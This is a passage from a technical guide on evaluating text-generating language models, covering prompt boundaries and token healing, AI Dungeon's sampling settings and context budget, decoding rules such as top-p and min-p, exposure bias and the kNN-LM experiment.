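The largest model is best at the first line and worst at the whole suggestion. Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect that larger models write longer suggestions, which run past the end of the code block and become wrong. Perplexity would probably favour the largest model, as RepoBench does, because perplexity mostly measures how well a model predicts continuing text rather than when to stop. JetBrains designed the second benchmark to resemble its own product, so the reversal may be smaller elsewhere. Developers can also train models to stop sooner. The base version of JetBrains' model, Mellum, wrote about 16 lines per suggestion, and after further training on realistic completions it wrote 7 or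 8.

### Prompts that end inside a token

A perplexity test also can't detect a fault that occurs where the prompt ends. The tokenizer treats a user's prompt as complete text, so it always puts a token boundary after the last character. If the user stopped in the middle of a word, that boundary falls where one almost never occurred in training. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, call this the prompt boundary problem.

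One example is the prompt "Hello wor", given to OLMo 2 1B. The tokenizer splits it into "Hello" and " wor", and the natural continuation is "ld". But in the training text, the tokenizer always split "Hello world" into "Hello" and " world", so "ld" never followed " wor". The model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03, so adding three correct letters to the prompt makes the correct completion about 60 times less likely.

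The user wants a continuation of a string of characters, however the tokenizer happens to divide it. The probability to sample from is

$$P(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{P(\text{text begins with prompt + completion})}{P(\text{text begins with prompt})}$$

Both probabilities on the right are sums over every token sequence that fits the characters. Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, calculates them efficiently. It lists the sequences that cover the prompt and that the tokenizer could produce, such as "Hello" followed by " world" or by " work". Only the last token may extend beyond the prompt. ByteSampler then picks one sequence at random according to the model's probabilities, and ordinary generation continues from there. For 100-character prompts, the model processes an average of 24.2 tokens instead of 23.5.

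A simpler remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt, then allows only next tokens that begin with the removed characters. The JetBrains autocomplete uses a version of it because its tokenizer turns common phrases such as "for i in range(" into single tokens, so the cursor is often inside a token.

Hayase and colleagues cut 100,000 English documents at random characters and had OLMo 2 1B predict the next character. They did the same in Chinese with Qwen3-1.7B. The methods had these accuracies:

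| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continuation | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Token healing | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

In English, ordinary continuation had a loss of 6.94 bits (base-2 logarithms) per character, against 0.87 for ByteSampler. On the same kind of text, ordinary token-by-token scoring gave OLMo 2 1B a loss of 0.85 bits per character, or a perplexity of about 14. That test can't reveal the fault with prompts that end inside a word, because the tokenizer processes each document whole. Two products that run the same model, one with token healing and one without, would have the same perplexity but very different outputs.

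Random cuts make the problem look larger than it is for many products. In Hayase and colleagues' samples of English text, about 80% of random cuts fell inside a word. Autocomplete that runs while people type has this problem constantly, but someone who finishes a word before requesting text avoids most of it. A trailing space can still cause trouble. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* explains that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, usually generates a space as part of the next word, so a prompt that already ends in a space tends to get a poor completion. In Chinese, finishing a word doesn't guarantee a safe boundary, because the language has no spaces between words and a token can span several of them.

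A short output has little chance to recover from a bad first token, which can occur when the prompt ends partway through what would normally be a single token. The specification should therefore record where prompts end and whether the product corrects the token boundary. Test prompts should end where users stop typing, because cutting human texts only between tokens would hide the problem again.

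### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, made by Latitude, is an interactive fiction game in which players type their characters' actions. Players choose among many models, and AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences* lists suggested settings for each, some contributed by players. The page suggests a maximum reply length of 150 tokens for many models and any length for most others. The table shows four of the models, with the context limits for the lowest and highest subscriptions that include each one.

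| Model | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Presence penalty | Frequency penalty | Context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbinger | 1.3 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0 | 2K to 32K |
| Hearthfire | 0.9 | 75 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0 | 2K to 32K |
| Nova | 1 | 400 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 4K to 64K |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2K to 128K |

A presence penalty lowers the chance of any token that has already appeared by the same amount however often it appeared, while a frequency penalty grows with each use. AI Dungeon's *All About AI Model Settings* warns that a high frequency penalty also suppresses common words and character names. It gives 0.8 as a common default temperature, so most of the suggested temperatures make the text more random than the default would. Harbinger and Hearthfire come from neighbouring versions of the same Mistral model, yet their suggested settings differ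 widely.

The trimming rules also affect what players read. AI Dungeon's *How are AI responses generated?* explains that in 2023 the server generated several replies, trimmed them to full sentences, ranked them and showed the best one. The server often stored the others in case the player asked for a retry. Sometimes the player got no text, which, according to Latitude's *Why isn’t the AI isn't generating anything?*, generally happened when the model began to write the player's next action or produced the end-of-text token.

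Identifying who wrote the context is harder for AI Dungeon than for an autocomplete tool. The player writes the actions and can edit or erase anything. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* describes players who "sculpt" the replies by retrying and changing them, which also determines the context for later replies. Other parts of the context may come from different models. Two of AI Dungeon's model options, Dynamic Small and Dynamic Large, switch at random among several models that the company doesn't name, chosen partly based on player feedback and retention. A model in that rotation has to continue text that other models wrote, and neither human text nor its own output reproduces that situation.

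In 2020, people tried out GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a much more restricted system. The game's founder, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), called it a poor test of GPT-3's general abilities. The game ran a version fine-tuned on text adventures, used only the last 1,000 or so tokens of context, cut off outputs at certain points and disabled some tokens. When a player wrote a custom opening, an older model, GPT-2, generated the first addition to it, so anyone who judged GPT-3 from that passage was judging the wrong model. Because of these differences, GPT-3's perplexity would also have been a poor predictor of the game's quality.

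Disabling tokens has side effects. Latitude let players ban words such as "suddenly", which some associated with their character's death. If a banned word consisted of several tokens, the system made the first one less likely, which could also block harmless words that began with the same token.

### How much of the story the model can see

The lengths in the specification show how much of a game the model has in view. Let $W$ be the context window, $r$ the length of a reply and $a$ the length of a player's action, all in tokens. If the story fills the whole window, then

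$$\text{turns in view} = \frac{W}{r+a} \qquad \text{model's share of the story} = \frac{r}{r+a} \qquad \text{share out of view at turn } t = 1 - \frac{W}{t(r+a)}$$

With 150-token replies and 20-token actions, a 4,096-token window holds about 24 turns, and the model wrote 88% of the story text. By turn 100, the story is 17,000 tokens long and 76% of it is outside the window. The game's 2020 window of 1,000 tokens would have held fewer than six such turns.

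In practice, the story's recent history gets much less than the whole context window. AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* divides the context into required and dynamic parts. The required parts, which include the instructions, plot notes, a story summary and the latest action, normally take at most 70% of the window. The system gives about half of the remaining space to the story's recent history, a quarter to story cards (notes on characters and places, inserted when certain words appear) and a quarter to stored memories. If the player turns memories off, the history gets up to three quarters of that space.

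Suppose the required parts take 1,000 tokens. The table compares the number of turns in view if the story had the whole window with the number under AI Dungeon's actual division:

| Window (tokens) | Turns in view, story only | Turns in view, AI Dungeon's division | Story out of view at turn 100, AI Dungeon's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 12 | 3 | 97% |
| 4,096 | 24 | 9 | 91% |
| 16,384 | 96 | 45 | 55% |
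| 32,768 | 193 | 93 | 7% |
| 131,072 | 771 | 383 | 0% |

A free player's 2K window might therefore hold three turns, while a top subscriber's window on the same model holds the whole game. The two cases need different tests. The free player's case stays close to a short-prompt problem even after hours of play. AI Dungeon's *How do I manage my Context?* explains that if the player entered a room five actions ago and the context includes only the last two, the model may have the player enter the room again.

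AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?* explains that models automatically summarize the story, so some of the lost text returns as summaries. These replace the original wording with more model-written text, so the player's own share of the context may be even smaller than the 12% that the lengths suggest. That share also falls whenever the player presses "continue" instead of typing an action, and rises when the player edits the text.

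Retries affect more than length, because the player keeps only the replies that seem good enough. If a player finds 60% of a model's replies acceptable and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one acceptable reply in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. AI Dungeon warns that the first few retries on most models resemble each other because the system generates them all at once, so the real gain is smaller. A model with varied replies could therefore serve players better than one whose single replies are slightly better on average. Testers can't tell whether it does unless the specification records how many attempts a player usually makes.

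## Choose the decoding rule before comparing models

The decoding rule affects the quality of a model's writing but not its perplexity on human text, so a test of generated text always evaluates the model together with its rule. A tester who runs every candidate on the same default settings may simply pick the model that suits those settings.

### Why a better rule can have infinite perplexity

Suppose a model gives the four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.8, and rescales them to 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. The fourth token now has a probability of zero. If a human writer used that token, the loss on it is infinite, which makes the perplexity of the whole passage infinite. If human writers choose the fourth token 5% of the time, and every step of a 100-token passage looks like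 this one, 99.4% of passages contain it at least once and so have infinite perplexity.

Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 may still produce better text than pure sampling. In a real vocabulary, the last 5% of the probability is spread over tens of thousands of tokens, and Holtzman and colleagues argue that models give this tail too much probability in total. Human writers use rare words that fit the context, but a random draw from the tail usually doesn't fit. If every tail token were a bad choice, a 30-token output from pure sampling would contain at least one 79% of the time, and an output from top-p sampling would contain none.

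Holtzman and colleagues met this problem in their own evaluation. One of their scores used the probability of each text under the decoding rule, and top-k and top-p sampling scored almost zero on it even though people preferred their output. They solved the problem by mixing 10% of the model's original probabilities back in. In the four-token example, this gives the fourth token a probability of 0.005. If human writers choose tokens with the model's original probabilities, the perplexity is then finite, at 3.36, but still worse than the 3.13 for pure sampling.

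*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why discarding unlikely tokens works. It proves that a rule that sets a minimum token probability can guarantee that every token it picks has a true probability above zero. For example, if a model's probability for a token is never wrong by more than 0.001, human writers must sometimes use any token that the model gives more than 0.001. Below that level, the model's probability could be entirely due to error.

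### Good likelihood with bad samples, and the reverse

The general argument predates today's language models and comes from work on images. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show that a model can produce good samples and have poor log-likelihood, or the reverse. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real data. For a text of a given length, higher log-likelihood means lower perplexity.

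A model with a bad likelihood can easily produce good samples. For example, if a program printed random articles from its training data, its output would be well written, but it would have infinite perplexity on any article it had not stored, because it would give that article zero probability.

The opposite case uses a good model $p$ and a terrible one $q$, such as random noise. A combined model uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ the other 99%, so 99% of its samples are noise. Its loss on a real image $x$ is

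$$-\ln\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \le -\ln p(x) + \ln 100$$

The combined model's total loss on an image is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.61, higher than the good model's. Even for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands. On a text of 1,000 tokens, the extra 4.61 would raise a perplexity of 10 to at most 10.05. On a text of 30 tokens, the perplexity could rise to 11.7, so the fault is easier to notice on short test texts.

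The construction is less of a threat to a tool that starts from a human prompt. Theis and colleagues calculate how the balance between the two models shifts once the combined model has seen some real data:

$$\text{weight on } p = \sigma\left(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the noise model picks uniformly from 50,000 tokens, which gives it a loss of 10.8 per token, and the good model has a loss of 4 per token on the opening of a text. After two tokens of human text, the weight on the good model rises from 1% to more than 99.9%, so almost any prompt would stop the noise from appearing.

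Suppose that the noise is mixed in at every token instead of once per text, so that a model draws each token from $p$ with probability 0.95 and from the noise with probability 0.05. Its perplexity on human text is at most 5.3% higher than that of $p$, because each human token keeps at least 95% of its probability. But 79% of its 30-token outputs contain at least one noise token, whatever the prompt. A decoding rule such as top-p sampling would remove nearly all of these tokens, because the noise adds only one millionth to the probability of each of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The model would then write about as well as $p$ does.

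Theis and colleagues also mention contrary evidence from an earlier study of small image patches, in which models with higher likelihoods produced samples that fooled people more often. However, all the models in that study had the same training objective, and the correlation might not hold for models trained with different objectives.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, identify a related problem in language models. Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often its top choice is right. In their simplest case, a model chooses between two answers, is right with frequency $a$ and always gives its preferred answer a probability of $c$. Its average loss is

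$$-a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.7 has a loss of 0.61. One that is right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.95 has a loss of 0.79, because it is just as confident when it is wrong. The first model has lower perplexity, but the second gives more right answers under greedy decoding, which uses only the order of the probabilities.

### How GPT-2 writes under different rules

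Holtzman and colleagues tested many decoding rules on one model, GPT-2 Large. They generated 5,000 passages with each rule and calculated their perplexity under the same model. They also counted the passages that ended in a loop, defined as a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times. For the sampling rules, they calculated HUSE, a score based on how well a classifier can separate human passages from generated ones using the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each passage seems. Twenty people rated each of 200 passages. A higher score means the generated text is harder to separate from human text.

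| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

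Every row uses the same model, but the perplexity of its own text ranges from 1.48 to 22.73, and the share of passages that end in a loop ranges from 0.22% to 73.66%. Loops arise because each repetition makes a phrase more probable, so greedy decoding rarely leaves a loop once it starts. Human writing is much less predictable than the text to which a model assigns the highest probability. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious, and conclude that generated text should be about as predictable as human text.

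HUSE measures diversity as well as quality. Top-k sampling with k = 40 scores only 0.19, partly because its text is more predictable than human text and therefore easy for the classifier to recognise. Diversity matters less for a tool that shows each user one short suggestion, so a decoding rule with a low HUSE score might suit it well.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested a situation closer to a short-output tool. They gave the same size of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a news article and had it write exactly 30 tokens. In one experiment, crowd workers rated 100 continuations whose probabilities varied widely. Rated quality rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell, which they call the likelihood trap. One continuation at −14 repeated the prompt, one at −74 was a reasonable sentence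 about a football team, and one at −229 was gibberish.

For a 30-token text, a log-likelihood of −58 means an average loss of 1.9, or a perplexity of about 7. That is close to what Holtzman and colleagues measured for top-k sampling with k = 40, and well below their figure for human text. The match is rough because the two studies used texts of different lengths, but it suggests that people judging a single short output prefer it to be more predictable than human writing. Fewer than 0.5% of the continuations GPT-2 produced by pure sampling were above the turning point, so the trap mainly affects rules that search for probable text, such as greedy decoding and beam search.

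In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested four rules at five settings each. They collected over 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 outputs and used entropy to measure the diversity of each setting. Pure sampling was the most diverse and had the lowest quality. At the same entropy, top-p, top-k and temperature sampling were about equally good across a wide range of entropy levels. At low entropy, top-p was best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Testing only one setting per rule could have ranked these three in almost any order.

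The fourth rule, which Zhang and colleagues designed, favoured continuations that were probable as a whole and discarded those above the turning point. It did worse than the others. In a further test, raters preferred text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to pure samples with the same total probability. Equally probable texts can therefore differ in quality, depending on the rule that produced them.

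*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See et al., 2019) compared the smallest GPT-2, further trained on stories, with the Fusion Model, an earlier system designed for writing stories. Both wrote 150-word stories from prompts that averaged 28 words. GPT-2's per-word perplexity on human-written stories was 31.5, and the Fusion Model's was 37.5.

GPT-2, which had the lower perplexity, was better at picking the true prompt of a human story from ten candidates by comparing probabilities. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the Fusion Model. It was also better at recognising stories with two sentences swapped, and its own stories were more closely related to their prompts. But at the same value of k, it repeated itself almost as much as the Fusion Model did. At k = 10, 42% of the words in a Fusion Model story were distinct, compared with 60% in human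 stories, and both models approached the human figure as k grew. The choice of k affected repetition far more than the choice of model did, even though GPT-2 had 45 times more training data. See and colleagues collected no human ratings, and they note that stories written with a high k matched human statistics but often made little sense.

*Mirostat* takes the control of predictability further. The user of this decoding rule sets a target for how surprising the text should be, and the rule adjusts itself after every token. Surprise is another word for the loss on a token. According to *Mirostat* (2020), one version works as follows:

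1. Set a limit on surprise, starting at twice the target, and discard all tokens above it.
2. Sample a token from the rest and subtract the target from its surprise to get the error.
3. Multiply the error by a small number, the learning rate, subtract the result from the limit, and repeat.

With a target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit starts at 6. If the first token has a surprise of 1, the error is −2 and the limit rises to 6.2, which allows slightly less predictable tokens at the next step. Because a user can set the perplexity of generated text almost at will, a low perplexity is weak evidence about the model unless the tester also knows the decoding rule.

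### The dispute over min-p sampling

Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05 when the top token has a probability of 0.5, and 0.09 when it has a probability of 0.9. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Turning Up the Heat* as a way to keep text coherent at high temperatures.

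In their example, a sentence about rainbows needs the word "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, but a temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4%. At that temperature, top-p sampling raises it only to 38.2% because it keeps many unsuitable words, while min-p sampling raises it to 80.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p beat other rules on science questions, school mathematics and creative writing. They also asked 54 people to rate stories that Llama 3 70B wrote from the prompt "Write me a creative story?", and concluded that people preferred min-p for both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed this evidence and disagreed with the conclusions. Their main objections were:

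- **Missing scores.** The participants had also rated plain sampling, but the original paper left out those scores, a third of the total. A later version includes them.
- **A badly tuned rival.** The original analysis pooled all the settings into one test. One of them was top-p with p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and gave poor results.
- **Weak statistics.** In the setting meant to produce diverse text, min-p was significantly better than a rival in 5 of 12 comparisons, and in only 1 after a correction for the number of tests.
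- **Unequal tuning.** For the creative-writing benchmark, where a model judge compared texts, min-p had about twice as many settings to choose from as top-p and about ten times as many as plain sampling. The paper also reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p.

Unequal tuning can make two equally good decoding rules appear different. Suppose that every setting of both rules has a true win rate of 50%, and that each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a tester tries two settings of the first rule and 20 of the second, and reports the best result for each, the reported win rates will average 51.1% and 53.7%. For comparison, the creative-writing benchmark originally showed a gap of 1.9 points between min-p and top-p at a temperature of 1.

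To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models on school mathematics problems, using 31 temperatures and six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. They then randomly drew the same number of settings for each rule and compared the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. After they corrected the prompt format, it did better on 2 of 12 models.

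Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature because users often choose a temperature first. They also cite other developers who replicated their benchmark results, and they say their findings were reinforced by a second human study that used a complete story instead of short paragraphs. Schaeffer and colleagues argue from the same data that min-p beat its rivals only at settings where every rule scored lower than it did at other settings, so a user looking for the best stories would not choose them.

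The disagreement is therefore largely about whether high temperatures are worth using at all. In Nguyen and colleagues' own results for Mistral 7B on school mathematics, min-p solved 18.4% of problems at a temperature of 1.5, while top-p solved 0.7%. At a temperature of 0.7, min-p solved 35.2% and top-p solved 36.1%. Someone who wants correct answers is better off lowering the temperature, and the choice of rule then hardly matters. The high-temperature results could still be useful to a writer who wants unusual stories, but the human ratings don't show a clear gain for min-p.

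### Newer models

The GPT-2 studies found a large gap between pure sampling and rules that exclude unlikely tokens. Newer models seem to need these rules less at ordinary temperatures. When people rated stories that Llama 3 70B wrote at a temperature of 1, in the setting meant to produce diverse text, pure sampling scored 7.96 out of 10 for quality, top-p 7.67 and min-p 8.02. Everyone rated the same three stories from each setting, so this is weak evidence about the rules, but pure sampling was no longer far behind.

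La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Most default temperatures fall between 0.6 and 1.0. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, while the other seven lost at most 10. The loss came mostly from outputs that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer, and the share of completed wrong answers didn't rise.

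Truncating low-probability tokens helped mainly where the temperature had already lowered accuracy. For six models that kept their accuracy, the largest gain from any truncation rule at temperature 0.7 or 1.0 was 3.3 points, and most differences were smaller. For the four fragile models on which La Rosa compared the rules at 1.3, every rule improved accuracy. This fits both sides of the min-p dispute, because the original gains were real but appeared at temperatures where the accuracy of plain sampling had collapsed.

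Fragility also depends on post-training. Hermes-3 and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points while Llama 3.1 lost 38. A setting that suits one version of a model may be wrong for another. AI Dungeon's suggested temperature of 1.3 for Harbinger is at the level where six of La Rosa's models failed, though the game combines it with top-k and top-p.

Output length also matters. La Rosa tested models at temperatures up to 2.0, and they collapsed at lower temperatures on the task with longer answers. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) found that the average gain from its truncation rule on reasoning benchmarks grew from 1.9 points with a budget of 8,000 tokens to 5.2 with 32,000. A badly sampled token can affect much more of the text that follows in a long story than in a 30-token reply.

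Most of this recent evidence comes from questions with one right answer. La Rosa didn't test open-ended writing, and accuracy can't show whether a higher temperature makes stories more varied. *p-less Sampling* (2025) included creative writing among its five datasets. It found that a truncation rule with no setting to tune performed well across temperatures, while competing rules did worse as the temperature rose. On this evidence, a tester can't assume that a newer model needs the settings that suited GPT-2, or that it needs none.

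### Sweep the settings for each model

If the product can use different settings for different models, each candidate should have its own. The tester should tune them all equally:

1. **Choose a grid.** Give every model the same number of settings, such as plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 and top-p at three values for each temperature. Include the model developer's recommended settings, and leave out any that the product can't use.
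2. **Generate from the same prompts.** Match the prompts, the output length and the trimming rules to the specification of use, and draw several outputs per prompt.
3. **Discard broken settings.** Count the outputs that end in a loop or run on to the limit when they should have stopped. La Rosa found that counts of this kind separate fragile models from robust ones without any answer key.
4. **Measure quality.** Have people compare pairs of outputs from the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that raters agreed better on which of two texts was better than on a grade for each.
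5. **Measure diversity.** For each setting, average the loss on the generated tokens, using the probabilities after the decoding rule has changed them. Greedy decoding has a diversity of zero by this measure. As with per-position loss, count per character if the tokenizers differ.
6. **Confirm the choice.** Pick the best setting for each model, then compare the models again on new prompts, because the best score in a sweep is usually partly luck.

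The comparison should cover the whole curve of quality against diversity. Suppose two models, C and D, have these results, where quality is the share of comparisons won against a fixed set of reference outputs:

| Temperature | C: diversity | C: quality | D: diversity | D: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 62% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 57% | 2.6 | 52% |
| 1.3 | 2.7 | 45% | 3.4 | 30% |

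At a shared temperature of 1.0, C wins by 57% to 52%, but D's outputs are much more diverse. When the models are matched for diversity, D wins by 66% to 57% at a diversity of about 2 and by 52% to 45% at about 2.6. A tester who used the common default of 1.0 for both would choose the worse model. If the curves cross, the better model depends on the product. An autocomplete that shows one suggestion needs quality at low diversity, while a story game with a retry button needs varied outputs.

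The test report should list every chosen setting and the order in which the software applies them. In the four-token example, top-p sampling at 0.9 followed by a temperature of 2 never produces the fourth token. If the temperature is applied first, it flattens the probabilities to 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. Top-p then keeps all four tokens, and the fourth appears 12% of the time. Popular programs differ in their default order. In La Rosa's tests, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, but the effect can be larger at high temperatures. The report should also include the software's name and version and the number of settings tried for each model, so that readers can judge how much of a small lead might come from tuning.

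## Test the model on its own output

A decoding rule that produces good text for 30 tokens may not do so for 3,000, because by then the model is mostly continuing its own writing. The resulting loss of quality, called exposure bias, could stay constant or grow with length. A small, constant loss would matter about as much for autocomplete as for a long story, but a growing loss could ruin the story while hardly affecting autocomplete.

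### Swap the context

The most direct test is to give the model two contexts of the same length, one written by humans and one by the model, and compare what it writes next. He, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on a transformer trained on Wikipedia in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019). They gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by either the next stretch of the real article or a stretch the model had written. The model then wrote 20 more tokens. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of human text would be clearly better, and the gap would widen as the stretches grew longer.

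Crowd workers rated 250 continuations for each condition from 0 to 5, with five people rating each one:

| Length of the stretch (tokens) | Quality after human text | Quality after model text | Consistency after human text | Consistency after model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The gap is about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the context, and neither gap grows with length. Automatic scores that measure overlap with human text also differ by 1% or less. Flaws in the context may cause part of the consistency gap, since a text can't easily be consistent with a flawed context.

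He and colleagues also shuffled the words of the human text that the model was given as context. The overlap scores were then 6 to 10% lower than after intact text, but the gap shrank as the model wrote more tokens. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it stops errors from building up.

He and colleagues use a toy example to show what serious exposure bias would require. Suppose human texts start with A or B equally often, but a model starts with A 90% of the time. Its probabilities for the second letter are off by 0.4 after A and exactly right after B. The average error is 0.2 after human openings and 0.36 after the model's own, or 1.8 times as large. The researchers argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model tends to predict best after the openings it has seen most often, which are also the ones it writes most often.

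The evidence is limited because the contexts were at most about 100 tokens long and the model was small by current standards. The ratio also doesn't measure overall quality, since a model that ignored its context entirely would pass the test while writing nonsense.

Another possible test is to let a model write a passage, then return to the human article and measure how well the model predicts the real next word. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Replacing 32 tokens of human text with GPT-2 output raised the loss on the next human token by 8.7 with pure sampling and 9.6 with greedy decoding, while replacing them with random tokens raised it by only 6.4. Fluent text takes the passage in a direction the article doesn't follow, so the model confidently predicts the wrong next token. The test should therefore let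 the model continue freely from each context.

For a product, the procedure is:

1. **Collect human texts** at least as long as the product's longest output, and use their openings as prompts.
2. **Choose several lengths** from the specification of use, such as 150, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens for a story.
3. **Build two contexts at each length.** One is the human text up to that point. The other is the prompt followed by the model's own output under the chosen decoding rule.
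4. **Generate the next 150 tokens from both,** and have people rate the results without knowing which context came first.
5. **Measure entropy and repetition** in both sets of continuations, and repetition in the human text as well.

If quality falls with length only when the model wrote the context, exposure bias is the likely cause. If quality also falls when the model didn't write the context, the model has trouble with long contexts in general. The tester should compare the same prompts at every length. Otherwise, outputs that stop early drop out, and measurements at longer lengths cover a different set of texts.

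Entropy should be compared with that of human text because generated text normally becomes more predictable to the model as it gets longer. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), the average log-probability of generated tokens rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after position 20. According to *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026), very low entropy that persists points to overconfidence and repetition, while abnormally high entropy means the model is uncertain. Variety between outputs can also shrink with length. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared how models and the training text continued the same opening tokens, and the gap in diversity generally grew with length.

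### The kNN-LM experiment

A model can become much better at predicting human text without writing any better. Wang and colleagues, in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), showed this with a method that adds a searchable memory to an existing language model. The name stands for k-nearest-neighbour language model, and it works as follows:

1. The model reads a large collection of text. For every position it stores a vector, which is a list of numbers representing the context, together with the token that came next.
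2. When the model has to predict a token, the system turns the current context into a vector and finds the stored vectors closest to it.
3. Each stored neighbour counts towards the token that followed it, and closer neighbours count for more. This gives a second set of next-token probabilities.
4. The system mixes the two sets:

$$P'(w) = \lambda\, P_{\text{kNN}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{LM}}(w)$$

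Here $\lambda$ is the weight on retrieval, which was 0.25 in this experiment. Suppose the next word is a rare name that the language model gives a probability of 0.02, while the neighbours give it 0.6. The mixture gives it 0.165, and the loss falls from 3.91 to 1.80. If the word after that is an ordinary one, with a probability of 0.6 from the model and 0.2 from the neighbours, the mixture gives it 0.5, and the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.69. The decrease in loss on the rare name is more than eleven times the increase on the ordinary word.

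The language model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, further trained on Wikipedia articles. The memory held 117 million entries from the same articles. Wang and colleagues also tested TRIME, a model trained to use retrieval. They gave each system the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 passages from the held-out articles and generated the next 150 using top-p sampling with p = 0.8. MAUVE, in the table, measures how close a set of generated texts is to a set of human texts.

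| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with retrieval | TRIME without external retrieval | TRIME with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text (lower is better) | 14.8 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| MAUVE (higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Perplexity of the output under GPT-3 (lower is better) | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| Relevance to the prompt (higher is better) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
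| Overlap of names with the real article (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Repeated words (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Perplexity on human text fell substantially for both systems, but the scores for the generated text were flat or slightly worse, apart from a small drop in repetition. GPT-2's gain in MAUVE did not hold with top-k sampling, where the model scored 0.807 without retrieval and 0.793 with it.

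Three English teachers and editors then compared 45 pairs of continuations, one from GPT-2 and one from the same model with retrieval. They preferred plain GPT-2 51% of the time and found 37% of the choices difficult. All three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs, not much more than the roughly 11 expected by chance. With 135 judgments, the 51% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so retrieval could still help or hurt slightly. Both systems made glaring mistakes. In a GPT-2 text, a person born in 1584 was still alive in 1742, and in a text written with retrieval, a northbound highway curved both northeast and northwest.

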